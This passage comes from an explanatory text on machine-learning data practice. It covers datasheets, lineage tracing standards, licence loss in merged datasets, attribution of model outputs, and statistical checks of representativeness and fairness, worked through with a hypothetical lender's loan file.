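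The experiment was small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Boyd wrote the datasheet, so the result shows what a careful datasheet might do. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. The experiment measured only whether people noticed a problem, and producing a fairer model would take several more steps.

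Boyd suggests an easier measure that might help, which is to ask developers about ethical issues from time to time. By the end of their interviews, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue, though eight had done so only during the interview. They seem to have known enough to see a problem but not to have considered it part of their job. If they were asked in every meeting, however, developers could soon start answering "no" automatically.

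The datasheets that Heger and colleagues collected were much worse than Boyd's. Only one of the 11 they analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. Asked to describe the labels, one wrote that "the comments are labeled". The exercise was artificial. Participants got all the questions at once in a 15-page document, with no guidance on when to answer them, and they had no use for the result. Heger and colleagues therefore say that the exercise was not an evaluation of datasheets. It does show what people produce when documentation is voluntary and they have little time for it.

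Participants saw benefits in documentation, such as training new colleagues faster and being interrupted less, but most didn't connect the documentation questions with fairness or harm until an interviewer prompted them. They cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than whether they should. Heger and colleagues concluded that a form should explain what harm each question is meant to prevent and who will read the answers. It should also hide questions that don't apply and be built into the tools people already use, with all records in one searchable place. They also recommended automating simple entries and leaving judgements to people.

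### How records fail

Many records are bad because teams wrote them too late. By then the people who collected the data may have left, and the writer has to guess or leave a gap. Such a record typically describes the dataset's purpose and uses well but has little on collection and processing. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that these two sections were the least complete for public datasets. Another sign of a late record is that every answer has the same date, shortly before a release or an audit. Late records also tend to describe what the team did, but not why or which options it rejected.

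Copying documentation from another dataset can introduce errors. Suppose the lender reused a good datasheet for its city file to document the merged one. The datasheet would define default as 90 days without payment, which is wrong for the rural records, whereas a blank might have prompted someone to ask for the definition. Copied text often contains details that don't fit, such as a count of 92,000 for a file with 100,000 rows, or a field that no longer exists. Identical wording about the limits of two very different datasets is also suspicious.

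Even an accurate record goes out of date if nobody has to update it. *Symphony* (2022) points out that datasheets and similar documents are separate from the data they describe, so people have to update them by hand. One of Heger's participants would have little confidence in a two-year-old datasheet, and several preferred to read the code that produced the dataset. Code is more likely to be current, and it shows exactly how the lender joined its files. But it shows what the rural bank meant by "default" only if a programmer left a comment about it. Readers can spot a stale record by comparing its date with that of the last change to the data, and by checking whether the contact address still works.

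The most harmful gap is usually in the account of a dataset's limits. Writers leave the question about unsuitable uses blank, answer "none", or list only what the law or company policy forbids. Some of Heger's participants objected that they couldn't predict every future use, but they only needed to describe the limits they knew about. The lender knows whom its file leaves out and which labels it doubts, even though it can't foresee every model that someone might build from the file. If a record names weaknesses in the composition section but reports no unsuitable uses, the writer probably hasn't thought about what those weaknesses mean for a user.

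*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, in which documentation emerged as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use. According to the interviews, the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

### Drafting with language models

Language models can write a fluent description of a dataset in seconds, which is enough for some purposes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoDDG* that descriptions generated from tables made datasets considerably easier to find through a search engine. Documentation that people rely on to choose training data has to meet a higher standard.

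In *Less Is More?*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) had four small language models describe 252 public datasets from London. Each model received first only the title, then the title and column names, and finally some sample rows as well. Another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. All four models scored highest with the title alone. Adding column names lowered their average scores by 0.07 to 0.22 points, and adding sample rows recovered only part of the loss.

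This is probably because complete, readable prose earned high marks. A model given only a title could invent plausible details, such as how often the publisher updated the data, and nobody checked them. One model made up data sources for a dataset called "Financial Capability and Child Poverty". The marking model also preferred descriptions generated from full information to the publishers' own for 73% to 93% of datasets, depending on the generating model. Gan and colleagues warn that it may favour text written in the style of a language model. For the lender, an invented detail would be worse than a blank. A model given a column called "default" might well add that it means 90 days without payment, which is a common definition but wrong for 8,000 of the records.

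*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models omit when they write documentation. Ten models were given research papers and asked to fill in cards for the datasets or models described in them. The results were compared with reference cards based on the paper, the project's code repository and its page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. On dataset cards, the best model filled in 70% of the fields that the reference cards covered, and the other nine filled in between 28% and 56%. Averaged over all ten, completeness was above 70% for basic details but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. Letting a model read the repository and Hugging Face page as well as the paper made almost no difference to the quality of its cards.

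Even the 70% may be too high, because the best model had helped to build the reference cards. Language models wrote those cards, and people checked only a sample of 100. The measure also counts any field that has an entry, even if the entry is wrong. The models in both studies were small or dated from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but they still could not report a definition of default that nobody wrote down.

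Gebru and colleagues oppose automatic datasheets for another reason. Creators are supposed to reflect on their choices while they write, and better models wouldn't change that. Heger's participants, however, wanted as much automation as possible. A reasonable division is to let software fill in counts, dates, file formats and approvals, and to have people explain why they made the dataset and what nobody should use it for. A language model could still help with these explanations by pointing out thin answers and prompting the writer to expand on them. *MetaGAI* recommends treating generated cards as drafts for people to review. The reviewer should know how the data came about, because anyone else would find it hard to tell a good guess from a fact.

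### Whether it costs too much

The most common complaint is about time. Most of Heger's participants took between half an hour and three hours to complete the exercise. The one who gave detailed answers took five to six hours, spending one or two on the questions and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. A few hours is little compared with the time it takes to build a dataset, but these figures leave out the time needed to track down missing facts, which hardly anyone in the study tried to do. A company with thousands of datasets would also have to do this work for each one and repeat part of it after every change.

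Gebru and colleagues reply that writing a datasheet saves people from answering the same questions repeatedly. The interviews only partly support this, since one participant complained that colleagues glanced at the team's documentation and then arranged a meeting anyway. There is better evidence that missing records cause problems. Another team at the company had built a model on a dataset before finding that nobody had documented where the data came from, which made otherwise valuable data useless. The team then started writing its own datasheets without being told to.

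The person who documents a dataset often isn't the one who benefits. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork", one interview participant said. Managers can change this by counting documentation as part of the job or by making it useful to the writer, whereas shorter forms and better tools only reduce the effort. Participants said they would be more willing to write documentation if it sped up internal approval of their datasets.

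Companies also worry about what a record might reveal. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk or give away confidential information. The lender's sheet, for instance, records that 720 labels are wrong. A lawyer might prefer to leave that out, but without it the lender could keep refusing reliable borrowers without knowing why. Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who can read a record, and to publish a shorter version if outsiders need one.

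The objection is strongest for a table that one analyst uses twice and deletes, where a few lines on source and purpose should be enough, and much weaker for data used to make decisions about people. Many datasets fall in between, and their creators can't always tell which will last. One of Heger's participants assumed that a dataset becomes irrelevant once its project ends, but others regretted that colleagues kept repeating work because they didn't know what data already existed. A sensible rule for the lender would be to start with a short record for every file and require the full datasheet as soon as a second team wants the data or anyone trains a model on it.

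## Tracing data from source to trained model

The lender's datasheet describes the merged file, but it wouldn't help anyone find the collections team's copy. To find such copies, the lender needs the file's lineage. People can rarely reconstruct lineage afterwards, so software has to log each step as it happens.

### How to record lineage

Every version of a dataset needs a fixed identifier that is more than a file name, because someone can overwrite a file and keep its name. Once the lender has labelled a file "merged loans, version 3", any change must be saved as version 4. Software should also compute a content hash, a short string calculated from everything in the file. Changing one digit of one applicant's income produces a different hash, so anyone with a file and the logged hash can check that they match. The hash doesn't show whether the data is correct, and it changes even if someone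 only sorts the rows. The lender also has to keep its old versions, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash.

Every operation on the data then gets a log entry with the input versions, the output version, the code, the time and the person responsible. For a join, the entry should also give the field used to match records and the number of records without a match. For a filter, it should give the rule and the number of rows removed; for a label change, the old label, the new one and the reason. If the lender corrects its 720 rural labels, a later reader can learn from the log why those borrowers are no longer labelled as defaulters.

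The training run needs an entry too, linking the finished model to the exact versions of the data, code and settings used to train it. Without that link, the log traces the data only as far as a table, and nobody can tell which models were trained on it. Because the lender picked its 20,000 test records at random, the log should also identify those records. Otherwise someone could later test the model on records it was trained on.

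### Standards for lineage and provenance

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, provides a general vocabulary for such logs. It has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity, such as a join or a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. Agents can act for one another. If a supplier types up paper forms for the lender, the log can list the supplier as the lender's delegate, and the lender keeps some responsibility.

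W3C warns that the output of an activity does not necessarily derive from everything the activity used. A training program may open a table but ignore half its columns. PROV has a relation for derivation but no rule for deciding when it holds, so whoever keeps the log must decide.

PROV is only a vocabulary, so other software has to collect the facts. OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting them automatically. It describes datasets, jobs and runs. A job is a task, such as "merge the loan files", and a run is one execution of it. Data tools that support the standard report what each run read, what it wrote and when. Optional fields can hold the dataset's version, columns and owner, and the job's source code. A job can also train a machine learning model, so the same log can extend from a source table to a model.

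The standard has had a weakness with jobs that do several things at once, because software reading the log assumes by default that every input of a job feeds every output. Suppose one job reads an income table and a postcode table, and writes a separate summary of each. The lineage graph (a map of datasets and the links between them) would show four links, two of them false. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues propose that jobs explicitly list which inputs feed which outputs. They call the feature experimental, but OpenLineage's documentation for version 1.53.0 already specifies how to use it, in *Lineage Job Facet*.

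A third standard is for data that pass from one organisation to another. According to Cybersecurity Dive, nineteen member companies of the Data & Trust Alliance, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote its first version, released in July 2024. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas it covers: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, date, type of data, intended use and restrictions. Lineage here means identifiers or pointers to the records of the datasets that make up the current one. It does not include the details of each processing step.

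The standards body OASIS took over this work in 2025. Its new committee aimed to publish final standards by late that year, according to OASIS's *Call for Participation* (2025), but missed that date. The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for public comment until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). IBM reported that in its own tests of the earlier version, clearing data for use took 58% less time for outside data and 62% less for its own data. But IBM helped write the standards, and faster clearance doesn't mean that the records were accurate.

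The lender could use PROV's terms for its own log, OpenLineage to fill that log automatically, and the Alliance's format for files from suppliers. None of the three would reliably reveal a misunderstanding about what a column means. The baseline fields that Bobbit lists include the licence, the creation date and the storage location, but not whether "income" is monthly or annual.

### Following an income error forward

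Suppose the lender discovers that a supplier typed up 8,000 paper applications for the city branches and entered each applicant's monthly income as annual income. (These applications are separate from the 8,000 records from the rural bank.) A borrower who earns 36,000 a year appears in the file as earning 3,000.

To trace the damage, the lender looks up every log entry that has the supplier's file as an input and notes the outputs. It then does the same for each of those outputs until it finds no new ones.

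| Dataset or model | Built from | Wrong incomes |
|---|---|---|
| City applications | Supplier's file, branches' own records | 8,000 of 92,000 |
| Merged file | City applications, rural bank's file | 8,000 of 100,000 |
| Training table | Merged file | About 6,400 of 80,000 |
| Test table | Merged file | About 1,600 of 20,000 |
| **Credit model** | Training table | Learned from about 6,400 |
| Collections table | Merged file, borrowers labelled "default" only | About 400 of 5,800 |
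| **Collections model** | Collections table | Learned from about 400 |
| Branch planning table | Merged file, borrowers counted by postcode | None, as it doesn't use income |

The figure for the collections table assumes that these 8,000 borrowers defaulted at the usual city rate of 5%.

The error probably makes the credit model too lenient towards people whose income really is very low. Thousands of borrowers with a recorded income of around 3,000 repaid as reliably as everyone else in the city, so the model learns that a very low income adds little risk. As with the rural labels, the test wouldn't expose this.

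The trace also reveals errors that a search for the word "income" could miss. If the training table has a column for debts divided by income, that ratio is twelve times too high for the 6,400 borrowers, and correcting only the income column leaves it wrong. With the full list, the lender can plan repairs to both the tables and the models.

*Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) describes a similar chain in climate research, where an archive retracts a faulty dataset after other researchers have trained models on it. The paper also covers tracing in the opposite direction, where a reader uses a published forecast map's permanent identifier to follow it back through the model and its training data to the original measurements. For the lender, tracing back from a suspicious credit decision would lead to the supplier's name and file.

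### Tables, columns or single records

The lender has to choose how finely to trace, because finer tracing lets it answer more questions but requires many more links. The figures below are for the graph above, with about five columns per table.

| Level | Links to store | Question it can answer about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | Which tables and models might the supplier's file have affected? |
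| Column | About 50 | Which of them use income, or something calculated from it? |
| Record | Nearly 300,000 for five of the tables | Which applicants have the wrong income in each table? |

Table-level tracing takes little effort but raises false alarms. It would flag the branch planning table, and somebody would have to read the code to find that the table doesn't use income. Column-level tracing would show this immediately. Fifty links take up almost no storage, but software has to work them out from each job's code, and not all tools can. For example, OpenLineage's documentation for one set of Google tools lists column-level lineage for most of the data stores it covers but only table-level lineage for Bigtable.

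Tracing individual records takes the most work because the number of links grows with the number of rows and steps. The effort is worthwhile when the question concerns one person, such as an applicant who withdraws consent and wants to know where their data went. It also suits images, because people often copy them one at a time. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) stores each image's history inside the image file, so there is no separate file to lose. The history could still disappear if someone edits the image with a program that discards embedded metadata.

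The lender could trace the income error without full record-level tracing by giving every record a batch number for the delivery it came in and keeping that column in every later table. One filter would then find the supplier's 8,000 records in any of those tables. But the batch numbers are lost when a job combines many records into a total or an average. Column-level tracing with batch numbers seems a sensible default for a company of this kind.

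### Where tracing breaks

Most of the steps in the lender's graph took place inside one company. Tracing is much harder when the data, or the model itself, comes from elsewhere.

A company that buys data depends on the seller's records to trace it. The Alliance's format lets a seller point to the datasets it used, but this is of little use if the buyer can't open the records for those datasets. The seller may also have bought the data from someone else and not know where it originated. The buyer's best chance to ask is before paying, when it can still refuse the data.

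Scraped web data pose a different problem because both the pages and the permissions change. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated collectors should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked AI-related collectors supplied about 1% of the text. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7% overall, and 20% to 33% for text from the largest and most important sites. Terms of service were stricter and often conflicted with robots.txt. For C4, 45% of the text came from sites whose terms restricted such collection.

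C4 dates from April 2019, so most of these restrictions came after its data was collected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found something similar for CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from the web. CommonPool comes from the archive Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 robots.txt files name Common Crawl's collector. Site owners probably withdrew consent after the archive had saved their pages. A provenance record for scraped data should therefore include the address, the date of collection and the permissions on that date. Even a complete record does not settle whether a developer should keep using pages whose owners have since objected.

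Tracing synthetic data (data generated by a model) leads to a model whose own sources may be secret. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that synthetic text was growing faster than any other source in the public datasets they examined. It grew from less than a thousandth of the amount of encyclopaedia text in 2020 to about a tenth in 2024. For 15% of the synthetic datasets, the generator was recorded as ChatGPT with no version number, so nobody can trace them to a particular model or its training data.

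Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, has the same weakness. If the lender fine-tuned another firm's language model to answer customers' questions, its log could cover only the examples it added. Outsiders often can't even find out which model a product contains. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, looked at 54 AI systems involved in publicly reported incidents and could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them. They also describe LAION-5B, a public image dataset in which researchers found images of child sexual abuse. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained partly on this dataset, but poor records made it hard to tell which other models had used it.

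### Lost licences and sources

Public datasets often reach developers in large merged collections, and the original sources and licences can be lost at each merger. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured this loss. Its paper *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traces 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning language models. The team went through about 500 academic papers by hand to find out where the text came from.

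The hosting sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets at the time. Longpre and colleagues reduced that share to about 30% by going back to what the datasets' creators had written. They also report that the licence labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, often because someone had mistaken the licence of a dataset's code for that of its data.

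Those percentages include restricted datasets with no licence label. Outright errors were rarer but still serious. On Hugging Face, 122 datasets were labelled as allowing commercial use although the team classed them as non-commercial or academic only. They made up 7% of all the datasets but 26% of the 462 with a commercial label, the group a cautious company would choose from. The true share of errors may be somewhat lower, because the team counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and it is disputed whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the data themselves.

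The Initiative's larger audit in 2024 covered 3,916 text, speech and video datasets and compared each one's licence with the terms of its sources. Only about a quarter of the text datasets and a third of the others had non-commercial licences, but the licence conflicted with the terms of a source for 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video datasets. Speech and video came mostly from YouTube, whose terms prohibit outsiders from scraping its content. Longpre and colleagues counted a dataset as restricted if any one of its sources was, so these figures probably overstate how much of the content is restricted, but they are a fair measure of how often a licence label would mislead someone who relied on it.

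Researchers have since followed licences beyond datasets into models and software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) collected the descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and linked them to the programs that use them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) built a graph of 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. It checks whether each step includes the licence texts and notices needed for lawful reuse, since a label alone doesn't meet a licence's conditions.

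*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports the clearest result. Where a dataset had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, 95.1% of the applications at the end of the chain had one too. Licences with stronger obligations were kept in fewer than 7% of cases. Licences written specially for AI, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Developers would produce the same pattern if they labelled nearly everything as permissive out of habit, so the 95.1% is not evidence of careful tracing.

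*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that model publishers name their training datasets and each one's licence. Hugging Face already has a field for the datasets, and two standard formats for listing software components can represent the whole chain, but no tool fills them in automatically. Rights holders who need others to obey their terms should use contracts or control who gets access rather than rely on labels.

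### From a model's output back to its training data

Lineage can identify every record used to train a model, but not which records led to a particular output. Making that link is especially hard with large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, reviewed 95 publications up to March 2025 and concluded that such models cannot trace what they generate back to its sources. Training turns the data into weights, the model's adjustable numbers, which contain no links to the original documents.

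Researchers have several partial methods for tracing a model's output to its training data. The simplest is to search the data for passages that match the output word for word, which works well for long quotations. A match shows that the passage was in the data, but the model may have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of documents. The search also misses paraphrases.

Influence methods look for causes. The influence of a training record *z* on an output is the difference between two results:

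influence of *z* = output of the model trained on all the data − output of the model trained on all the data except *z*

Measuring this exactly for each of the lender's 80,000 training records would take 80,000 extra training runs. Researchers therefore estimate it by calculating how the weights would shift if *z* counted slightly less in training. The estimates can be poor for large models. Even exact values can mislead when many records have the same fault. Removing one of the 6,400 wrong incomes would barely change any applicant's score, because the model would still learn the same error from the other 6,399. Removing all 6,400 might change many scores. The lender could test that with one extra training run, but only if it can identify those records from its lineage records.

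Membership tests estimate whether a record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it better than similar records that can't have been in that data. They give a probability and work badly for text that appeared only once in a huge dataset. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text or images, can help show that material came from a particular model, though rewording text may erase them.

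Many chatbots now cite web pages that the program looks up when the user asks a question. The program gives these pages to the model along with the question. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that material supplied this way doesn't change the model's weights. A correct citation can therefore support an answer without showing anything about what the model learned in training, although it is easy to mistake for attribution to training data.

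Searching for matches and calculating influence both require the training data, which most leading developers keep secret. Publishing the weights alone doesn't solve this. Unless the developer releases its data, or a law requires it to disclose its sources, an outsider can do little more than run membership tests.

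## Checking whether a dataset represents the people affected

Once the lender knows which file trained its credit model, it can check whether the people in that file resemble those the model will score. Researchers disagree about what this requires. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) finds three uses of the term "representative sample": one that mirrors the population's proportions, one that includes enough people from every relevant group, and one that suits the question at hand. The first two can conflict because a proportional sample may include too few people from a small group. In a test set of 20,000 applicants that exactly mirrors the population, a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants has 100 people, of whom perhaps five default. A developer may therefore want a proportional dataset to estimate the model's average performance, and extra records from small groups to measure its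 performance for them.

### The procedure

1. Name the population of use: who the system will judge, where and when.
2. Choose the groups to compare, including combinations such as young rural applicants.
3. Find reference figures for each group's share of that population.
4. Compare those shares with the dataset's.
5. Test the finished model's errors separately for each group.

The lender's population of use is its future applicants, not its past borrowers or all of the country's adults, many of whom never apply for a loan. Planned changes can alter this population, so if the lender is about to launch a phone app, it should expect younger applicants than its branches attracted.

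The choice of groups depends on the task. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a Canadian cancer registry, recommends comparing training data with population figures for sex, age, ethnicity, smoking status and other illnesses. A lender might instead compare self-employed applicants with employees. It should choose the groups before it sees any results. Otherwise it could drop a group with an embarrassing result, or search through so many groups that some show a gap by chance.

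Reference figures are often the hardest part of this check. A census counts residents rather than loan applicants, so the lender would do better to use its own recent applications, including those it refused, adjusted for any planned changes. The dataset and the reference figures also have to use the same definitions. *Hidden Tails* (2026) found several mismatches in public files from LendingClub, a US online lender. For example, rejected applications list the amount requested, whereas issued loans can list a smaller amount that the credit department approved.

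### The lender's file by age

Suppose the lender expects 20% of its future applicants to be under 30, 50% to be 30 to 59, and 30% to be 60 or over. Dividing each group's share of the file by its expected share of applicants gives a ratio, which is 1 when the two shares match. Dividing the group's expected share of applicants by its share of the file gives the weight that would correct any mismatch.

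| Age | Share of applicants | Share of file | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 to 59 | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| 60 or over | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The file has half as many borrowers under 30 as it should. With these weights, the training program would multiply errors on borrowers under 30 by 2 and errors on borrowers aged 30 to 59 by about 0.75.

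Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of the loss, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 20,000 for the youngest group, 50,000 for the middle one and 30,000 for the oldest, or 100,000 in all. The squared weights add up to about 40,000 + 38,460 + 36,000 = 114,460. Dividing 100,000² by 114,460 gives about 87,400. An average over all applicants would be roughly as precise as one from 87,400 unweighted records, a small loss of precision in exchange for correcting the age mix.

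The figure measures only precision. *balance* (2023), which describes software for weighting samples, notes that Kish's measure assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The measure also leaves out selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a sample differ from those outside it. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a different effective sample size that includes this bias, and a very large sample can have a small effective size when calculated this way.

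Weighting can still remove much of the error when the reference figures cover the characteristics that caused the mismatch. *weightflow* (2026) simulated lower response from poorer areas and younger households in a household survey with a known poverty rate of 8.8%. The unadjusted estimate was 5.9%. Adjusting for non-response and for age, sex and region raised it to 8.4%, but the unequal weights reduced the effective sample size to about 70% of the actual one.

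The lender's weights add no information about young people, because the model still learns about them from the same 10,000 records. The shortage is worse for people who belong to both underrepresented groups. If age and place of residence are unrelated, young rural people make up 4% of applicants (20% of 20%) but only 0.8% of the file (10% of 8%). Their ratio is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for young people and 0.4 for rural people. Correcting it would take a weight of 5, so a few unusual borrowers could have a large effect on the model.

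### Why small groups defeat the test

The last step is to compare the model's errors by group. For credit scoring, *The more the merrier* (2025) recommends comparing error rates rather than requiring equal approval rates, partly because a default hurts the borrower more than the lender. The relevant errors are refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who can't repay.

Suppose the lender checks the repayment histories of 10,000 test records by hand, so that it can trust their labels. If about 5% of each age group defaulted, these records include 50 defaulters under 30 and 325 aged 30 to 59. The model misses 20% of each. The margin of error, for 95% confidence, is roughly:

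margin = 1.96 × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ number of defaulters)

| Group | Test records | Defaulters | Miss rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 | 6,500 | 325 | 20% | about 4 points |
| Under 30 | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | about 11 points |
| Under 30 and rural | about 80 | about 5 | 20% | about 35 points |

The true miss rate for young borrowers could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The model might miss young defaulters at half the rate of older ones, or at one and a half times that rate, even though the two age groups appear to get equal treatment. A measured gap of less than about 12 points between them could be chance. For young rural borrowers, one more or one fewer missed defaulter changes the rate by 20 points.

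The formula works poorly for groups this small. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), such intervals came close to their stated reliability only in groups of about 200 or more people. For the 50 young defaulters, a better formula (Wilson's) gives 11% to 33%, which is no more useful to the lender.

The number of test records can be misleading, because only defaulters count towards a miss rate. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about medical models, where precision depends on the number of ill patients in the smaller group. The lender can measure wrongful refusals much more precisely, because its sample includes 950 reliable young borrowers. If the model refuses 1.5% of them, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points.

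Checking all 20,000 test records would give 100 young defaulters and reduce the margin only to about 8 points. To get down to 4 points, the lender would need about 6,500 of the file's 10,000 young borrowers in its test set, which would leave few for training.

Published audits have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates by race for a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. The two smallest racial groups have 43 readmissions from 38 patients and 31 readmissions from 24 patients.

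An overall audit can also miss a high failure rate in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) works through an example in which a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users, three times the permitted rate, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases would have an 85% chance of passing the system, and an audit of 1,600 would almost certainly pass it. Sampling users at random would take 31,200 cases to guarantee a proper check of the small group.

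"No significant difference" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how many cases were tested. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) put a gap of 15 points into simulated data. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting group sizes and the smallest gap the test could detect, and calling a group "unresolved" if it is too small. The lender could then collect more records or combine similar groups, though combining them may hide harm to one of them. It could also look beyond error rates, for example at which inputs drive the decisions and how staff use the score.

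### Why representative data need not give a fair model

**Biased labels.** A dataset can include the right people and still label them wrongly. The standard example is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that guided the allocation of health care in the US. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the algorithm's developers used past health-care costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so their costs were low for how ill they were, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. Adding more Black patients would not have helped, because their costs would also have understated their illness.

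Giving the lender's rural records more weight would likewise amplify their wrong labels. Inputs can also be less accurate for some people. Alderman and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, clip-on devices that overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

A lender's file of loan outcomes leaves out refused applicants, who can be most of the people who apply. *Hidden Tails* reports that LendingClub had 53,367 issued loans with a known outcome in 2012, and 337,277 rejected applications without one. Nearly half of all applications had a credit score below 660, and the file contains no loans to anyone in that range.

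Age weights can't fix this. They work only if borrowers under 30 in the file resemble applicants under 30, but under the old rules the lender may have accepted only young people with unusually high incomes. Doubling their weight would double the influence of an unusual group. Lenders sometimes estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such attempt at a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and concludes that the data cannot identify the selection bias the method is meant to correct. The lender could observe some of these outcomes by accepting a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off, if it is willing to bear the losses.

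A **proxy** is an input that reveals something else about a person. If the lender deleted everyone's age, the model could still infer a lot about it from years in a job or the type of debt. This matters most when the labels are wrong, because a proxy lets the model apply the error to the whole group, as the postcode did for rural borrowers. Proxies are easy to overlook. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic for telling whether a gap came from proxies or from inconsistent labels. It classified all 144 simulated cases correctly when they specified the correct proxy columns. When they specified the wrong columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and it gave no warning.

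The relation between an input and the outcome can differ between groups. Two years in a job may be a warning sign in a borrower of 50 but normal in one of 24. A model that isn't given borrowers' ages has to use one rule for both, and with 65% of the records in the middle age group, it will mostly learn the rule that fits that group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases a model can predict better if its inputs include each person's group.

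Pfohl and colleagues also show that error rates can differ even when the data are representative and the model is as good as possible. Suppose, for this example only, that there are two kinds of applicant. The lender accepts everyone of the first kind, who have a 4% risk of default, and refuses everyone of the second, who have a 20% risk. The model identifies each applicant's kind correctly, and each kind has the same risk at every age, but the high-risk kind makes up 20% of applicants under 30 and 5% of those aged 30 to 59.

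| Out of 1,000 applicants | Under 30 | 30 to 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 50 |
| Would have repaid | 928 | 952 |
| Refused although they would have repaid | 160 (17%) | 40 (4%) |

Reliable young people are four times as likely to be refused, and better labels or more data would not change that unless the lender found an input that separates good from bad risks among applicants of the high-risk kind. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when real disparities exist, and recommend also comparing people with similar inputs. In this example, that comparison would show no difference between the age groups. This would explain the gap, but the lender would still have to decide whether refusing so many reliable young people is acceptable.

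### Whether more data narrows the gap

The idea that under-representation causes unfair models owes much to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It found that commercial programs for guessing gender from photographs were often wrong about darker-skinned women. The study tested combinations of skin type and sex, because an average for all women or for all darker-skinned people would have made the problem look smaller. But it tested finished products from outside, so it could not show how much of the gap in accuracy came from a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data.

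Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effect of such a shortage. They took seven public datasets, including census records, loans and chest X-rays, and removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but left the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The table below shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share of positive cases the model identified.

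| Change to the training data | Income, women and men | Chest X-rays, women and men | Loans, younger and older |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 80% of the group removed | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Whole group removed | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% of favourable labels changed | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| All favourable labels changed | 55 | 48 | 25 |

(For the X-rays, the "favourable" label is the presence of disease, since it leads to treatment.)

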